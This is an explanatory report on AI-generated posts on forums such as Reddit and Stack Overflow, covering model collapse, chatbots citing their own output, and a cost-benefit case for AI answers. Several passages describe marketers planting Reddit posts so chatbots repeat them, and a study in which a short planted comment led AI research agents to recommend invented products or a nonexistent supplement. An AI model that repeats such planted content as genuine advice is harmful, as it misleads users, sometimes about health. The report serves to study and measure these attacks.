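Keeping original human-written text in the training data is a better safeguard against model collapse for old forum subjects than for new ones. AI developers can keep training on Stack Overflow answers going back to 2008, but a programming tool released in 2026 has no answers from before ChatGPT. If chatbots write most posts about it, developers will have little human-written text to keep.

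### Chatbots that quote chatbots

Errors can return much faster when a chatbot searches the web and bases its answer on what it finds, a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), because nobody has to train a new model. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They asked a model the same question ten times using real web pages as sources, turned one or more of its answers into articles, put those among the sources, and repeated the process.

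In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the ten answers ended up essentially the same. When asked for the best streamers on Twitch, a live-video site, GPT-5.2 at first named some people in all ten answers and others in only two. After five rounds it named the same people every time, including one who had been in only half of the original answers. When the researchers did not add the model's own articles, the answers stayed varied.

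One article was often enough to start the process, because the models cited their own writing more often than its share of the sources would predict, even after the researchers accounted for quality. In the most realistic version, a search tool selected sources from a pool of the articles and the original pages, and between 74% and 83% of simulations still collapsed. But only the models published anything new in these simulations. On a real forum, people would keep posting, which would dilute the models' text. The researchers also left out factual questions, where identical answers are good if they are correct.

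Forums' share of this feedback depends on how often chatbots cite AI-written posts. *Synthetic Sources?* provides the most direct measurement. It put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and ran Pangram on the pages they cited. Pangram classified 61 of the 520 Reddit pages (12%) as AI-generated. Pangram found a similar rate, 11.6%, among the top-level Reddit posts seen by users of its extension, so chatbots may cite AI posts about as often as people come across them.

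The 12% is probably too low, because Pangram missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same share on Reddit, the true figure would be about 17%, though the 105 were news articles and people may have written some of them. But the 61 pages are only about 1 in 300 of all the cited pages that the study could read. The study also checked 200 of the cited pages that Pangram had flagged, on any website, for disclosure statements and found none.

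How much a chatbot relies on forum posts depends on the chatbot and the question. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, asked about subjects such as restaurants, antivirus software and dating apps. User-written sites made up 12.1% of the citations in reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research, and more than half of those citations were to Reddit. The share for OpenAI's equivalent was 0.4%.

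Estimates of AI text among all cited pages vary as widely. Druck and Smith classed 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as AI-generated, compared with 7.3% in *Synthetic Sources?*. They used GPTZero and counted "mixed" pages, and most of their questions compared products, brands or places, topics marketers write about a great deal. They work for Graphite, a marketing agency that tracks chatbots' answers.

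### Marketing posts written for chatbots

Companies have noticed that chatbots treat Reddit as a source of honest opinion. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes marketers who plant posts and comments so that chatbots will repeat them as genuine recommendations, a practice the industry calls generative engine optimisation. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM offers the service, said that ChatGPT had cited some of its posts within a day. Reddit had removed some of the same posts, and Ahmed's answer was to keep publishing new ones. Businesses are therefore paying for posts that add to reviewers' workload.

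Health forums are an obvious target for spam meant to influence chatbots. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, records a campaign that flooded r/biohackers, a subreddit about self-experimentation, with promotional and fake posts. The moderators changed their rules. According to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*, they were already worried about the safety of peptides and similar treatments, and about where members were buying them.

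Zhang and colleagues tested such planting on altered copies of web pages, without posting anything online. A short planted comment often got an invented product into the reports that three open-source AI research tools wrote. In a further test with one of these tools, 10% of the answers to 460 questions about supplements recommended a compound that does not exist. Excluding all user-written sites blocked the attack but also discarded real people's experience. The tests did not include moderators, who might have removed the comments before any tool read them.

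Reddit announced its response on 6 July 2026. Its automated systems had caught 25,000 "spammy posts and comments" a day in the first quarter, an increase it credited to better tools, not a rise in spam. It checks new accounts for suspicious signals before they can post, and uses language models to find coordinated fake enthusiasm that older systems missed. It also removes almost 2 million fake votes from posts each day, according to Social Media Today. Users saw 20% less spam than a year earlier, according to The Star.

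These figures cover every kind of spam, so they don't show how much of it AI wrote or how much marketers aimed at chatbots. They also include only the spam Reddit caught. Software has not replaced volunteer moderators, who made more than 52% of removals in the second half of 2025.

Some of the planted posts may be easy to avoid because they cluster by subject. Siege Media, a marketing agency, ran Pangram on 802 Reddit posts. It chose them using the Reddit pages that AI search tools cited most in February and March 2026. Communities for technology, marketing and business software had an average AI score of 0.215 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.001 for the others, such as travel and personal finance. The agency did not measure why people posted, and professionals who use AI for all their writing could produce the same pattern without trying to influence a chatbot. Its figures for single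 subreddits are based on as few as four posts.

### The case for AI answers

AI text doesn't always leave a site worse off, although the harms above assume it does. Many questions never get an answer. An AI answer to one of them doesn't compete with a careful human answer, and if it is right, later visitors can find it too. Stack Exchange built its Answer Assistant for such questions. AI may also speed up answers that people would have written anyway, which would help explain why accepted answers arrived more slowly in some communities after they banned AI text.

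Whether an AI answer helps depends on the cost of its mistakes. If *p* is the chance that it is right, *B* the benefit of a right answer and *C* the harm of a wrong one, posting it does more good than harm when:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, answers have to be right more than 80% of the time to do more good than harm overall. GPT-3.5 was well short of that on Stack Overflow questions, and the models of 2025 were close to it. If a reader can test an answer in a minute, a wrong one does little harm, and even a mediocre answer is worth having. For a question about drug doses, the harm may be so large that 95% accuracy isn't enough. Unanswered questions are probably harder than average, so a model should be less accurate on them than it is in general.

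Askers can ask a chatbot themselves, so a pasted answer adds most when the poster has done something the asker couldn't, such as testing the code or choosing the right one of three suggestions. Checking also protects the training data. Predictions of model collapse are based on models learning from unselected output, whereas an answer that somebody has tested and corrected contains new information from outside the model.

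These benefits don't depend on hiding the AI's part. A correct answer to a neglected question is just as useful when it is labelled as AI-generated, and readers who see the label know to test it. People writing in a second language benefit most clearly from not disclosing. A chatbot can turn their knowledge into fluent English, but if they disclose the help, they risk losing readers' trust even though the ideas are their own. Nobody seems to have counted how many people contribute to English-language forums only because a chatbot helps them write, or how many would stop if they had to disclose it.
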